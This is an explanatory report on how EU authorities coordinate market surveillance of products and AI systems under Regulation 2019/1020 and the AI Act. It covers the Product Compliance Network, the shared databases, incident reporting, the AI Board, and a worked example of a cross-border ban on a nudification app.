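# How EU countries coordinate market surveillance of AI systems: the Union Product Compliance Network, the AI Board and the shared databases

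## The network of national product authorities set up in 2019

Market surveillance is the work that public authorities do to ensure that products on the market comply with EU law. The member states are responsible for this work, and each appoints its own market surveillance authorities. Some countries have one body for many kinds of product, while others have a separate body for each. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, these authorities also check AI systems, although the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some of them itself. The same product is often sold in many countries, so the authorities need ways to share findings, divide the work and settle disagreements. The general arrangements for this cooperation date from 2019 and cover products of all kinds. The AI Act added bodies and procedures for AI.

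Most of these rules are Union harmonisation legislation, meaning EU laws that set the same product requirements in every member state. The maker of a swing that meets the toy rules can therefore sell it in both Portugal and Finland. Larcher and Robouch (2020), in *Good practices for joint Market Surveillance actions*, a report from the Commission's research service, cite an estimate that products under such rules are worth €2,400 billion a year, 69% of the value of everything manufactured in the EU. Companies don't need approval from a market surveillance authority before they start selling, and the authorities mostly act once products are on sale.

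Goods move freely across the EU, but a national authority can use its powers only in its own country. The Swedish authority can search a warehouse in Malmö without warning, buy samples under a cover identity, take them apart and, if the company will not fix a fault, ban the product in Sweden, but it cannot do any of this to an importer in Lisbon. Larcher and Robouch point out that companies tend to treat the EU as one market. A trader caught in one country can move the goods to another where no authority has any record of the problem. EU lawmakers wanted to close that gap, among others, with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance. In the recitals, they also gave a commercial reason: non-compliant products distort competition with companies that follow the rules.

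### How AI systems come under it

The AI Act is largely built as a product law. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work other than for medical or safety reasons. Article 6 defines which AI systems are high-risk, and these must meet detailed requirements on matters such as documentation, data and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that other EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because of its use, such as screening job applicants.

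In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) lists two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act.

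Article 74 of the AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems. Authorities must read "product" in the regulation as including AI systems, and "economic operator", its term for manufacturers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain, as including all operators under the AI Act. These include deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Rules that authorities had been applying to products such as toys and fridges therefore now cover recruitment software too. Where a particular product law regulates the same point more specifically, that law applies instead of the regulation's general rules, and the AI Act has its own procedure for AI systems that present a risk.

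### Who sits in the Network

Under Article 10 of the 2019 regulation, every member state appoints a single liaison office, which gives outsiders one point of contact even where a country has several authorities. The office represents the agreed position of the country's market surveillance authorities and of the authorities that control goods at the border. It also passes on the national market surveillance strategy, which each country must draw up at least every four years, and helps when an authority needs something from its counterpart abroad.

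Officials who enforce the same EU product law meet in an administrative cooperation group, or ADCO. The members are national market surveillance authorities, joined where appropriate by single liaison offices. The Commission attends, and a group may invite industry, consumer bodies or test laboratories when relevant. Article 11 obliges authorities to participate actively. Under Article 32, the groups work towards uniform application of the law they cover. They set up cross-border projects, develop common methods, compare national practice and evaluate products, including the test methods and risk assessments. When Larcher and Robouch wrote, the groups met one to several times a year, and all the chairs met the Commission twice a year. According to the AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, a sub-group of the AI Board, the AI Act's committee of member states, fills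 this role for AI.

The Union Product Compliance Network (the Network, or EUPCN) sits above these groups. Articles 29 and 30 give seats to each member state, including someone from its single liaison office and, if the country wishes, a national expert. The chairs of the cooperation groups and the Commission have seats too, and the Commission also provides the secretariat. A cooperation group on toys talks about toys; the Network is supposed to deal with whatever cuts across sectors. Its list of tasks in Article 31 is long and rather loose:

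- adopting a work programme and identifying common priorities
- coordinating the cooperation groups
- organising joint testing projects that span several sectors
- arranging training, staff exchanges and information campaigns
- evaluating the national strategies
- advising the Commission on the shared databases

The Network started work in 2021. In a March 2024 Commission presentation, *Strengthening compliance with EU product rules*, Roeland (2024) counted 20 meetings by then and put the financing at €15 million a year. That is very little compared with a market of €2,400 billion, though the member states also pay for their own inspectors.

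### Asking another country's authority for help

Articles 22 to 24 set out the procedure when, for example, the Swedish authority is investigating a swing and an importer in Portugal has the technical documents it needs.

An authority may ask its counterpart in another EU country for help only when it cannot finish its investigation because, despite all appropriate efforts, it cannot get some of the information. It sends a reasoned request on an electronic form through ICSMS, the database in which EU authorities share product investigations. If Sweden asks Portugal for help, for example, the request must include everything Portugal needs in order to act, including any evidence that only Sweden can obtain. The two authorities may deal with each other directly or through their single liaison offices. If they cannot agree on a language, Sweden writes in Swedish, Portugal replies in Portuguese,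 and each arranges the translation of what it receives.

Portugal must supply the information without delay and within 30 days at the latest, investigating if necessary. Portugal decides which information is relevant to whether the swing complies. Sweden stays responsible for the case unless Portugal agrees to take it over.

Portugal may refuse if Sweden has not shown why it needs the information to establish non-compliance, or if Portugal demonstrates reasonable grounds for believing that answering would "substantially impair the execution of its own activities".

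If information is not enough and ending the problem requires action in Portugal, such as an order to the importer, Sweden can request enforcement measures under Article 23. Portugal must then use its own powers to end the non-compliance and tell Sweden what it has done or intends to do. Here the deadline is "without delay" rather than a fixed number of days. Portugal may refuse if it concludes that Sweden has given too little information, if it considers the request contrary to Union harmonisation legislation, or if complying would substantially impair its own work.

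That last ground for refusal looks like the weak point of the arrangement. Authorities in countries where large importers and manufacturers are based are the most likely to receive many requests, and an understaffed authority could invoke this ground in good faith quite often. Articles 22 to 24 name nobody who could overrule a refusal. The Network may discuss questions that arise from mutual assistance, but it cannot order an authority to answer a request.

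### When one country's finding counts in the others

Removing a product from 27 national markets through mutual assistance would be slow, so under Article 11(9), once a market surveillance authority in one member state has decided that a product is non-compliant, authorities in all the others must presume the same. They do not have to test it again, and Article 11(6) allows them to use the first authority's evidence without further formalities.

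The presumption comes at the end of a national procedure. When an authority finds a fault, it must require the company to correct it within a set period. Before ordering any measure, it must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard, except in urgent cases. If the company does not correct the fault, the authority restricts or bans the product, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and informs the Commission and the other member states through ICSMS. Under Article 16(7), the other authorities must then take the necessary measures in their own countries. This duty to act on another authority's work is probably the strongest tool in the 2019 regulation.

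An authority in another country can rebut the presumption only if its own investigation, taking into account anything the company submits, reaches the opposite conclusion. On the wording of Article 11(9), a single contrary finding in one other country seems to lift the presumption everywhere, which would leave the remaining authorities with two conflicting decisions and no automatic way to resolve the conflict. Under the Union safeguard procedure, which exists for such cases, the Commission decides whether the original national measure was justified. If it was, every member state has to follow it.

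Authorities can also get around the border problem less formally. The Network's handbook, *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), advises them to take up a fault with the manufacturer or importer before, or at the same time as, the local shop. This is because the manufacturer or importer can correct the product across the whole EU, while a shop can only clear its own shelves. If the product is corrected across the EU, other authorities may not need to act.

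### A joint test of swings and climbing frames

Authorities also work together before anyone has made a finding. The Commission funds joint testing campaigns called Joint Actions on Compliance of Products (JACOP), which cover different product sectors in turn. *Toys (Indoor climbing toys, Swings and Activity towers)*, a completed campaign from the 2024 round, involved 14 authorities from 12 EU countries plus Iceland and Norway.

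The authorities first agreed on which toys to cover and which clauses of the European toy safety standards to test, leaving out chemical tests. They then chose one laboratory for all of them to use. Between May and August 2024 they collected 89 toys from their own markets and sent them to the laboratory. It checked for hazards such as gaps that could trap a child's head, unstable frames and small parts, while each authority checked the warnings and instructions in its national language. In November they met to review the results and work out how to assess the risks.

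Of the 89 toys, 74 (83%) failed at least one laboratory test. Including problems with warnings and instructions, 77 failed. The authorities rated 23 of these as a serious risk and another 27 as a high risk. Toys bought online failed laboratory tests much more often than those from physical shops, with 57 of 62 failing compared with 17 of 27.

Each authority picked its own samples, and authorities generally look where they expect problems, so these numbers do not mean that four in five swings in Europe are dangerous. JACOP's final report on the whole 2024 round warns that the results are not statistically representative. The toy report compares the 83% with a failure rate of 43% in a similar campaign in 2020, but that campaign covered a different mix of products, so it is hard to tell whether compliance got worse.

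By mid-March 2025 the authorities had taken 57 follow-up measures and recorded 48 of them in ICSMS. The Austrian authority BAVG counts 20 recalls, eight withdrawals and eight sales bans among them. Each country decides under its own procedures what to do about a bad swing, because the joint work ends with the test results and a shared discussion of risk.

The toys were one of 16 product groups that year. Across all of them, JACOP reports, 65 authorities had 407 products assessed, and 268 (66%) fell short. Failure rates varied widely, from 11 of 12 child car seats to almost none of the fridges. Follow-up on 69 of the 268 products was still open when the final report came out, and some products had left the market before authorities acted. Ten months passed between the first toy purchases and the cut-off date for counting measures, which is tolerable for a climbing frame but would be awkward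 for software updated every few weeks.

None of the 16 groups was chosen to test AI. A newer campaign came a little closer by including robots and electronic pets, but its laboratory tests were for radio interference. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) covers 88 products from 13 countries. Of these, 53 failed the laboratory tests, and 71 had failed once missing warnings and markings were also counted. Authorities had banned sales of 22 products by June 2026.

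### What binds and what is only guidance

Almost nothing the Network produces is binding. Under Article 30(7), it tries to reach consensus, and its decisions are "legally non-binding recommendations". This applies to its priorities and its evaluations of national strategies as well as its handbooks. The introduction to *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* states that only the legislation has legal force and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of it. An authority breaks no rule if it ignores the advice to contact the manufacturer and spends its time on local shops.

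The regulation, not the Network, requires authorities to answer requests for assistance, respect the presumption and take part in their cooperation groups. A national ban binds the company concerned. The Commission can also adopt binding rules on how authorities carry out checks, including their frequency and the number of samples, for products where specific risks or serious breaches are repeatedly found (Article 11(4)). It must consult the Network first, but the Network cannot block the rules.

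The Network therefore has little power over a member state that neglects market surveillance. Article 10 of the 2019 regulation obliges each country to give its authorities enough money and competent staff, but the Network can only recommend that it do so. The usual remedy would be for the Commission to take the country to court, which is slow and rather drastic for a shortage of inspectors. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, argues that the surveillance system is "still not working as it should" and wants the regulation changed as part of the planned European Product Act.

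## The shared databases, and what the AI Act sends to them

EU authorities record their product cases in two databases run by the European Commission. ICSMS holds investigations of every kind, while Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX, is the rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. An authority that finds a fridge with a false energy label needs to use only ICSMS, but if the fridge can catch fire, the authority also has to send an alert through Safety Gate.

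Both systems originated before the 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Safety Gate, formerly called RAPEX, started in 2003. Regulation 765/2008, the previous general law, required the Commission to keep an archive of market surveillance information and told authorities to report serious risks through RAPEX. The 2019 regulation specified what authorities must put in the archive. In December 2024 the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products generally, replaced the directive on which RAPEX was based, but the 2019 regulation still uses the name RAPEX.

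### What goes into ICSMS

Article 34 of the European Union's 2019 regulation requires a market surveillance authority to make an entry once it has done an "in-depth check of compliance" on a product. The authority must enter its test reports, any ban, withdrawal or recall it ordered, any corrective action by the company, any readily available injury reports, and any objections from other countries. The same list applies when border authorities have held up a product at import.

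Other information is optional. The regulation doesn't define "in-depth", so authorities have some room to decide what they record, and an empty search result in ICSMS doesn't prove that nobody has checked the product. But authorities must enter test reports even for products that passed, which can save a second authority the cost of repeating the test.

Single liaison offices enter the national strategy and administrative details, such as which authority is responsible for what, in ICSMS. Customs authorities must send relevant import data, and the Commission must build a connection to their systems for this purpose. All these bodies can read ICSMS. A separate public page gives key information to consumers.

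### When an authority must send an alert

An authority sends an alert when a product poses a serious risk, meaning one that it judges to need rapid intervention based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. The harm need not be immediate. Under Article 20 of the 2019 regulation, the authority must notify the Commission immediately if it takes or plans a measure against such a product and the problem extends beyond its own country. It must also report voluntary action by a company, such as a recall started by the importer.

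The alert has to identify the product and describe its origin, supply chain and risk, along with the measures and how long they will last. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission then checks the information and shares it with the other countries, whose authorities look for the product on their own markets. The validated alert then appears on the public Safety Gate portal. Article 20 also requires a data link between Safety Gate and ICSMS so that authorities don't have to enter the same case twice.

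### From a test in Austria to a shop in Slovenia

For example, Austria was the first country to report an inflatable swim seat for young children that came from China, according to *EU records highest number of product safety alerts in over 20 years*, an article from Spielwarenmesse, the Nuremberg toy fair. The seat looked harmless, but a child could drown while using it.

Under the rules, the Austrian authority tests a seat and assesses the risk. If the risk is serious, it has the seats withdrawn or recalled, or bans their sale, and sends the alert. The test report should go into ICSMS. If a shop in Slovenia sells the same seat, the Slovenian authority reads the alert, finds the seat and can rely on the Austrian evidence. The Austrian finding normally counts in Slovenia too, so the Slovenian authority must also act and record what it did.

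Customs officers can stop new shipments at the border. If they suspect a product is dangerous, they suspend its release and tell the market surveillance authority, which has four working days to ask them to keep holding it. If the authority confirms a serious risk, officers mark the consignment in the customs system as a dangerous product that may not enter the market. This matters for swim seats because three-quarters of dangerous products originate outside the EU, according to Spielwarenmesse.

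### How many alerts lead to action

National authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most in any year so far, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). That was 13% more than in 2024 and over twice the number in 2022. They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, a rise of 35%. Cosmetics made up 36% of the alerts and toys 16%, and more than half of all alerts involved chemical risks, according to *EU report on product safety in the single market* (Mazzantini, 2026).

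Dividing the two totals gives about 1.2 follow-up actions per alert, which is low for an EU-wide system. That is partly because many products are sold in only a few countries, and an authority that searches and finds nothing may have no action to report. Still, the figure suggests that most alerts don't lead to bans in many countries. The consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews that the alerts are only the tip of the iceberg. A rise in alerts could also reflect better detection rather than an increase in dangerous products.

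The General Product Safety Regulation requires online marketplaces to register on the Safety Gate portal and name a contact point, so that authorities know where to send an order to remove a listing. In 2025 only 53% of the marketplaces that authorities checked had done this. In the 2026 product safety sweep, a coordinated check by national authorities, the share was 91%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

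The 2026 sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. Only 58% of the listings identified the product and gave details of both the manufacturer and the person responsible for it in the EU. Authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about listings that broke the rules. The 2025 sweep, the first of its kind, led to 252 orders, according to the European Commission's summary, but it covered only childcare products.

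Registration has improved, but that is the easy part. Inspectors checked whether the required information was there, not whether the baby carriers were safe. The gaps in the listings matter more for enforcement, because an authority cannot question a manufacturer it cannot identify. BEUC's *EU must step up its efforts* similarly says that the requirement for foreign sellers to have a representative in the EU does not work in practice.

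### Reports of serious incidents with AI systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
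- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body.

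Article 73(11) of the AI Act, reprinted by the data protection firm DATUREX, links serious incidents to the product databases. It requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, even if they have taken no action on it, through the Safety Gate procedure in Article 20 of the 2019 regulation.

Article 20 and Article 73(11) don't fit together very well. An authority uses Article 20 when it has taken or planned a measure, or when a company has acted voluntarily, and the form of the alert follows from that. Article 73(11) also covers incidents on which nobody has yet acted. If recruitment software in Finland turns out to have rejected women unfairly, the Finnish authority may have to notify the case before it knows what went wrong, with no measure to describe. The AI Act doesn't say whether such a notification should appear on the public portal. Publishing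 an unproven suspicion would be hard on the provider, but if it stays confidential, other employers who use the software won't learn about it through the portal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision to report incidents to that office instead. The office must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the incident happens in Finland, the office must inform the Irish authority. The amendment doesn't mention the Finnish authority, though the office could still inform it. The amendment also doesn't carry over Article 73(11), so its wording doesn't require a Safety Gate notification.

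Other laws also take cases out of this channel. For medical devices with high-risk AI, providers report only fundamental-rights incidents under the AI Act, because device law has its own reporting system. Incidents with the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office under separate rules, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have also had reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of such products (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). A hacked AI system could therefore require reports to several bodies.

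The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is among the provisions that lawmakers postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. It is hard to see how a provider could be required to report incidents with a high-risk system before that definition applies. Companies can prepare with a draft reporting template, which the European Commission put out for comment in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025).

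### Bans and other national measures

When a national authority restricts or bans an AI system, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. ICSMS is the natural channel, as it is for bans on other products. Under Article 16 of the 2019 regulation, the ICSMS entry also counts as the notification that starts the objection period under the relevant product law. If the system presents a serious risk, the authority must also send a Safety Gate alert.

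The rules are less clear on whether the AI Office's own decisions go into ICSMS. The Digital Omnibus requires the office to publish decisions that find a breach or make a company's promises binding, with the names of the parties and any penalties. Recital 33 describes the office as having all the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority, which would include making entries in ICSMS. However, the new articles on its powers cite specific provisions of the 2019 regulation but not Article 34, which covers ICSMS. A national inspector who searches only ICSMS might therefore miss a decision by the AI Office.

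### The register of high-risk AI systems

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for a third database, a register set up by the Commission. Providers enter their high-risk systems in it before putting them on the market, and public bodies that use such systems register their use. These organisations supply the entries themselves, describing what a system is for, how it works in outline and where it is available. An entry does not mean that an authority has assessed or approved the system.

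Most of the register is open to the public. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and AI used in critical infrastructure is registered at national level. The register covers systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as those that screen job applicants. It leaves out systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so AI in a medical scanner would not appear there under the AI Act.

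Providers must also register a system that falls under one of the listed uses if they have concluded that it is not high-risk. Lawmakers kept this duty in the Digital Omnibus, calling the registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the form by deleting the provider's summary of why it considers the system not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the deletions make the register less useful for coordination, because an authority that doubts a provider's reasoning can no longer see from the entry which other countries the system is available in.

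Article 71 does not require a data link between the register and ICSMS or Safety Gate. The register records whether a system is on the market or has been recalled, but the provider has to keep this information up to date.

### Software in a database made for objects

A swim seat that fails a test in Vienna will fail the same test in Ljubljana, but this is much less certain for recruitment software, because the provider may have updated it in the meantime or the second employer may have chosen different settings. Software has no batch number, and its version number, if it has one, doesn't always show that an underlying model has changed. An authority would need to record the version, test date and settings, and preferably keep the inputs and outputs.

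This makes it awkward to apply the presumption that a product found non-compliant in one country is non-compliant everywhere. If Austria bans version 4.1 and the provider releases 4.2 a week later, the other authorities have to decide whether it is still the same product. Treating every update as a new product would let a provider escape any ban with a trivial change, but treating all versions as one product could punish a company that has fixed the fault. The 2019 regulation does not settle this. Authorities should probably ask whether the update affects the fault that the first authority found, but that requires technical work that the presumption was supposed to spare them.

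Remote updates also let a provider correct or switch off online software for every customer at once, whereas authorities can rarely get every dangerous swim seat back from people's homes. The AI Act takes account of this by defining a recall to include disabling a system as well as returning it. But the same update can erase evidence. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, which should help if the Office acts early enough. Border checks are of little use for downloaded software because it doesn't pass through customs.

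Harm to fundamental rights is a harder problem than updates. The 2019 regulation's definition of risk covers such harm because it includes public interests beyond health and safety. But a public alert works by telling the owner of a product to stop using it, and rejected job applicants don't own the recruitment software and may not know that it played any part. Discrimination is also harder to test for than a physical hazard, such as a gap that can trap a child's head. It may show up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, and whether a difference is unlawful can depend on the job and the employer's reasons. An alert could warn other employers, but reaching the people already harmed would require another measure, such as a duty on employers to contact them.

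The databases can still be useful for AI. Market surveillance authorities can already add information they consider useful to ICSMS, and they can demand access to embedded software where they need it to check a product. Adding fields for versions and settings would be a modest change, but rating the seriousness of a rights violation consistently across 27 countries would be much harder.

Few AI Act cases can have reached either database by December 2026. The Act's market surveillance chapter had applied for only four months, and the main duties for high-risk systems did not apply yet, so a case would have had to be based on another part of the Act, such as one of the prohibitions. An alert about a product that contains AI is also not necessarily an AI Act case. If authorities recall a talking robot because its battery overheats, for example, the alert has nothing to do with the AI Act.

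## The bodies and procedures that the AI Act added in 2024

The AI Act created the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board) and several smaller bodies to help national authorities apply the law consistently. National authorities normally decide what happens to a particular AI system, and the Commission settles disputes between them about bans. Neither the AI Board nor the smaller bodies can make these decisions.

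### The AI Board

Each member state has one representative on the Board, who serves a three-year term that can be renewed once, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*, the official online text as amended in July 2026. *Recital 149 Establishment of Regulation Board*, on ai-act-law.eu, allows a representative to be anyone from a public body who has the expertise and powers to coordinate their country's authorities, so they don't have to be an inspector.

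Only the member states have a vote on the AI Board. The AI Office attends without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, is an observer. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area but not the EU, are also observers. Moldova is now an observer too, according to Digital Watch's report on the Board's June 2026 meeting, *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The Board can invite other authorities and experts when a topic concerns them.

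One of the national representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, so the Commission has considerable influence over a body in which it has no vote. The Act leaves how the Board votes on most matters to the Board's rules of procedure, which need the support of two-thirds of the representatives, or 18 of 27. The Commission lists ten Board meetings between September 2024 and 18 November 2026.

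artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* lists the Board's 15 tasks, almost all of which begin with a verb such as "advise", "assist", "support" or "contribute". The Board shares expertise between countries, helps to assess officials' training needs and works towards common administrative practice. It can also issue opinions on its own initiative, for example on whether lawmakers should revise the list of prohibited practices. But it can't order a company to do anything or overrule a national authority.

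The Commission assesses codes of practice, which are sets of voluntary commitments that companies can sign to show how they comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it makes this assessment. The Commission and the Board both approved the code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026.

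### One contact point in each country

A country may have several market surveillance authorities for AI. The financial regulator normally supervises high-risk systems that banks use to provide financial services, while the authority for medical devices handles AI in scanners. One market surveillance authority in each country must therefore act as the single point of contact for the AI Act (Article 70, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and the Commission publishes the list of contacts. *Single Point of Contact*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the German one as the only contact for the Commission and for counterparts in other countries.

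The point of contact is easy to confuse with the single liaison office, which covers products of every kind. Each country's representative on the AI Board is also a "single contact point", but for dealings with the Board. A country can give all these roles to the same organisation, though the AI Act doesn't require it. An inspector in Slovenia with a question about German recruitment software could reasonably start with either the German liaison office or the German point of contact.

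### The Board's sub-groups

Article 65 requires the Board to have two standing sub-groups, one for notifying authorities and one for market surveillance authorities. Notifying authorities are the national bodies that designate and supervise notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess certain AI systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance sub-group matters more for cross-border enforcement because it also serves as the administrative cooperation group for the AI Act.

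That second function connects the Board to the Network, because the sub-group's chair can raise AI cases in the Network alongside the chairs for products such as toys or machinery. Under Recital 149, the Commission should also support the sub-group with market studies to identify problems that need urgent coordination. The sub-group cannot decide cases.

In the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), the AI Office asked governments to nominate members by 15 September 2025. It asked for one technical official and a substitute from each country's single point of contact. Countries that had not yet appointed their authorities could provisionally nominate someone from the body they expected to choose.

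The European Commission's *AI Office, AI Act and AI Board* (2024), a set of slides for medical device regulators, lists six more specialised groups that the Board was setting up in October 2024. A year later the Board added one on transparency, to accompany the Commission's work on guidelines and a code for the Act's labelling rules. In *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, Sioli (2025) asked for officials with expertise in those rules. A Portuguese government page from 2026, *The European governance model under the Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, names four further groups but doesn't say when they began.

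| Sub-groups | When they appear |
|---|---|
| Innovation ecosystem; prohibitions; standards; regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing schemes); general-purpose AI; overlap with medical device law | Starting in October 2024 |
| Market surveillance authorities; notifying authorities (both standing) | Nominations due in September 2025 |
| Transparency | First meeting planned for 23 October 2025 |
| Law enforcement and security; financial services; communicators (ad hoc); review of the rules of procedure (ad hoc) | On Portugal's list in 2026 |

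Some of these groups have published work that inspectors can use. For example, the medical devices group and the EU's existing coordination group for medical devices together wrote answers to common questions about how the AI Act fits with device law. The standards group surveyed national delegations about where they needed new or clearer technical standards.

### The advisory forum

The advisory forum represents companies, campaigners and researchers, and advises the Board and the Commission. The Commission appoints its members. *Article 67* of the AI Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between small firms and larger ones. Members serve two-year terms, which can be extended, and elect two co-chairs.

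The advisory forum has five permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The other seats were slow to fill. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission announced the forum's 174 members on 1 June 2026. The Board had already met seven times by then. More than 700 candidates had applied.

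The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. It may prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission", whereas the Board can also give advice without being asked. The Commission must consult the forum when it prepares requests for technical standards, or common specifications to use in their place. The forum has no part in individual cases, and it will probably influence market surveillance most through these consultations, since standards help determine what inspectors test for.

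Article 65 allows representatives of the advisory forum to attend "such sub-groups" of the Board as observers where appropriate. The phrase comes directly after a sentence about the additional sub-groups that the Board may create, so it probably covers only those, not the two standing ones. In its nomination letter, the AI Office also reminds governments that cooperation group meetings are only for market surveillance authorities and the Commission.

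The letter doesn't mention that a cooperation group may also invite outsiders. A consumer organisation from the forum could presumably be invited to a discussion of test methods, but it has no right to attend. Keeping outsiders away from ongoing investigations is sensible, because some of the forum's members come from the industry being investigated.

### A banned app in several countries

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which produce realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Suppose the Spanish authority finds one that a small company in Latvia built on another firm's image model and sells through its own website to users in Spain, Italy and Poland. The company calls it a photo editor, but it readily generates nude images of the people in the photos.

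The Spanish authority must first check that it is responsible for the case. The AI Office would normally have sole responsibility if the same company had made both the app and the underlying general-purpose model, or if the app were part of a very large online platform. Neither is true here, so the Spanish authority can use the national procedure in Article 79 of the AI Act, which applies when an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights.

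The authority evaluates whether the app complies with the Act. Because fundamental rights are at stake, it must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect them. The app is illegal if its purpose is to make such images. It is also illegal if they are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The app can therefore be illegal even though the company describes it as a photo editor. Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation.

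If the app breaks the law, the authority must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days. The same maximum applies to high-risk systems, unless the relevant product law sets a shorter one. Before issuing the order, the authority usually has to give the company at least 10 working days to be heard. Any correction must cover the whole EU, so the company can't block users in Spain and keep offering the app in Italy.

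At this stage Spain must also tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered, because the app is on sale elsewhere. They can examine the app themselves without waiting for a ban.

If the company does nothing, the Spanish authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the app in Spain, and notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. The notification must identify the app and its supply chain, explain the violation and the risk, and include the company's arguments. Spain can't close the company's office in Riga, but it can ask the Latvian authority to use its powers there under the mutual assistance rules.

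**Objections.** The other authorities and the Commission have 30 days to object after receiving the notification. For a high-risk system, they would have three months. If nobody objects, the Spanish measure counts as justified, and the authorities in the other countries must ensure that appropriate restrictions are imposed there without undue delay. Article 79 also requires them to report any measures of their own during this stage, which implies that they may act earlier.

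An objection is quite possible, because authorities can disagree about what counts as an adequate safeguard. Poland might decide that the company's filter is enough because it blocks most attempts, while Spain might object that users can get around it in a minute. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus say that safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but authorities can interpret "sufficiently" differently.

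**The Union safeguard procedure.** If Poland objects, the Commission consults the Spanish authority and the company, then decides whether the ban is justified. Article 81 of the AI Act gives it 60 days for a prohibited practice and six months in other cases. The Commission can also start this procedure itself if it considers the ban contrary to EU law. If it upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the app; otherwise, Spain must lift the ban.

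The 60 days run from Spain's notification, so if Poland objects on the last possible day, the Commission has only about 30 days left to hear both sides and decide. If Spain sent its notification on 1 February 2027, the objection period would end around 3 March and the Commission's deadline would be around 2 April. Under the limits for high-risk systems, those dates would move to around 1 May and 1 August. Article 81 has no rule for what happens if the Commission is late.

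| Step | Who decides | Prohibited practice | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | National authority | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Corrective action | National authority sets the deadline | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days, or less under product law |
| National ban and notification | National authority | Notification without undue delay | Notification without undue delay |
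| Objections | Other national authorities or the Commission | 30 days from receipt of the notification | Three months from receipt of the notification |
| Decision on a disputed ban | Commission | 60 days from the notification | Six months from the notification |
| Restrictions in other countries | Each national authority | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |

If the company takes the full 10 working days to respond and the full 15 to correct the app, a disputed ban takes a little over three months from the start of the hearing to the Commission's deadline. For a high-risk system, the process would take about seven months. Neither figure includes the time needed for the evaluation. Three months is quick for an EU procedure, but the makers of an app like this could put it back online under another name within hours.

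Articles 79 and 81 don't mention the AI Board. The Commission may ask for the Board's opinion in a dispute, and the Board may offer one, but the Commission doesn't have to follow it. Under data protection law, by contrast, the European Data Protection Board can settle certain disputes between national authorities with a binding decision. The AI Board's market surveillance sub-group could still be useful before anyone objects. If the Spanish and Polish inspectors compare their tests there, they may find that they tried different versions of the app.

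This procedure doesn't cover every AI system. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities instead use the procedure in the relevant product law if it has the same aim and gives equivalent protection. A dispute about AI in a medical device could therefore follow medical device law, which has its own time limits.

### Joint investigations

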